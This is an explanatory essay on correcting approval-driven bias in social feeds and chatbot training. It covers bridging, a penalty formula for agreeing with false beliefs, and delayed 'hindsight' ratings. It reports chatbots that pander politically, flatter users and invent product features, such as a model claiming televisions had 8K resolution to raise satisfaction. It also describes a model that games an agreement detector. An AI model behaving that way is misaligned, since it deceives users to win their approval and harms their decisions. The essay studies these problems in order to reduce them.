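Bridging can't catch an error that both groups share. If 60% of left-leaning raters and 60% of right-leaning raters prefer the answer that muscle turns into fat, politics explains none of the preference, and the false answer still ranks higher. The formula can also miss disagreements that don't follow the political divide. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), each of X's models represents a person's viewpoint as a single number. A note that misleads patients about something their doctors understand could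 still score well if it pleases both the left and the right.

Private conversations pose another difficulty because only one person sees the answer. A developer could ask people from opposed political groups to rate sample answers to public questions, then train the chatbot only on the appeal they share. An answer that pleased only the user's group would get no extra reward, which should reduce the political pandering that Bisbee and colleagues observed. This would help much less when a user asks whether they were right to shout at their brother. Raters from both groups would know only the user's account, and they might all prefer a comforting reply.

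Still, both systems can treat approval from one's own side as a sign of quality, and bridging addresses that fault. The evidence from Community Notes makes it reasonable to try bridging on chatbots' answers to political questions.

### Correcting a known bias

Changing the weights a feed gives to different types of engagement rarely helped much in Li and Gao's simulation. Of the 2,083 combinations they tried, 74.3% shifted exposure toward low-credibility sites, and only 1.0% achieved at least half the improvement of the threshold gate. Counting only replies and quote posts achieved 6.9% of the gate's improvement.

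The best combination ranked posts on predicted quotes alone and achieved 74.6% of the gate's improvement, but it would produce a very different feed. Among combinations that kept the order of posts close to X's own, the best achieved 24.3%. A platform that wants to keep roughly its current feed would therefore gain little from new weights.

Changing the weights can matter more in chatbot training, because some rewards measure something other than users' reactions. Han and colleagues, for example, used a helpfulness score alongside hearts. In the simulation of X, all the weights applied to predicted reactions, so changing them added no new information.

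Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction for chatbots, which subtracts a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average training weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If correcting answers have an average weight at least as high as agreeing ones, the penalty is zero and training is unchanged.

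In the muscle example, when 60% of raters prefer agreement, the formula sets the penalty λ to 0.41, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead. At β = 4, agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 68%. The penalty treats all agreeing answers alike, so the model can still learn which corrections people find clearest or kindest. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the result of ordinary training.

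The right penalty λ can depend on the optimisation pressure β. In the earlier example where a few agreeing answers score very highly, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but λ has to be 0.53 at β = 2 and 1.25 at β = 4. A developer who trained at β = 4 with λ still at 0.53 would see agreement rise from 30% to about 89%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

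The formula is simple, but the data it needs is hard to get. A developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising agreement everywhere would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The developer also needs a detector for agreement, which could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. The detector can make mistakes because users and chatbots often express positions indirectly, and training could exploit those mistakes. For example, a chatbot might learn to stop saying "you're right" but still present only the evidence that supports the user.

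Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version of the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. No one knows how much usefulness a chatbot would lose. In the courtroom experiment, a penalty on forbidden tactics reduced fabrication but made the prosecutors less persuasive.

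Even a perfect version would only keep the model as sycophantic as it was before training. It would not reduce errors in answers to neutral questions, which contain no false belief for the model to endorse.

The closest equivalent in a feed is a penalty on posts that a classifier labels as misleading. Li and Gao trained a small text classifier on 400 posts that a language model had rated, then multiplied each post's gated score by a factor based on the classifier's output. At full strength, this penalty moved misleading posts down but undid the gate's demotion of posts that relied on quick reactions. At a much lower strength, the posts most dependent on quick reactions kept 97% of their original demotion, and misleading posts moved down significantly more than others.

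With only 400 posts, this is a proof of concept. But it fits the case for the agreement penalty, since both corrections use information about the content that people's reactions don't provide. Both also require someone to decide first what is false, which platforms and developers had hoped ratings would let them avoid.

### Asking later

People can react quickly to a post or an answer and later regret the reaction. Milli and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplified divisive political posts that users, when asked, did not prefer. A platform could survey some of its users regularly and train its ranking on their answers. It would probably lose some engagement, because the current ranking selects posts for the reactions they draw.

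Surveys should help with posts that people dislike but can't resist. They are less useful against misinformation, because a reader who believes a false story has no reason to regret seeing it.

Waiting for a fact-check would solve that problem, but a feed can seldom wait. The most selective list of posts that X sends to AI note writers contains only posts that several users have asked to have checked. Half of them were more than ten hours old when they appeared on the list. If attention fades as quickly as Li and Gao's simulation assumes, over 80% of a post's first-day views have happened by then. The verdict therefore comes too late for most of the post's readers, though it can still inform how the feed ranks the author or source.

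Chatbot developers can wait longer for ratings, because many people ask similar questions and a late rating can still improve the next version. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given after the outcome would produce a more honest chatbot. They argue that an immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise that rating by making the user too optimistic.

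In their main experiment, a small Llama model advised a simulated customer on three products. The model had a table of the products' features, which the customer could not see. The customer scored −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

Suppose the customer wants 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the score is 0. A chatbot that invents the feature makes the customer happier at first, but the purchase scores −1. When Liang and colleagues trained the model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

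The researchers then had another language model simulate the purchase and its result, which the customer saw before giving a rating. With this change, satisfaction and the true score both rose during training, and the trained model's answer included the fact that no television met the requirement. The researchers found similar benefits for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The model trained on delayed ratings also did better in an online study with real participants.

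The effect extended beyond shopping. Training on immediate ratings in the store made the model less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model trained on delayed ratings did better. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on approval can increase false claims about the world, and that delaying the ratings can prevent this. But the models were small and old, and a language model stood in for the customers during training.

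Simulating the outcome avoids a long wait for real results, and the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If the simulator doesn't receive the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. However, a simulator that shares the chatbot's misconceptions may confirm them. For example, if both models have learned the myth that muscle turns into fat, the simulated user will conclude that the chatbot was right.

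Delayed ratings work best when users later get clear evidence of whether the chatbot was right, as they do when a television arrives without 8K resolution. A user who accepts a false rumour about a politician may never get such evidence and may keep rating the chatbot well, as some Claude users did after apparently adopting false beliefs.
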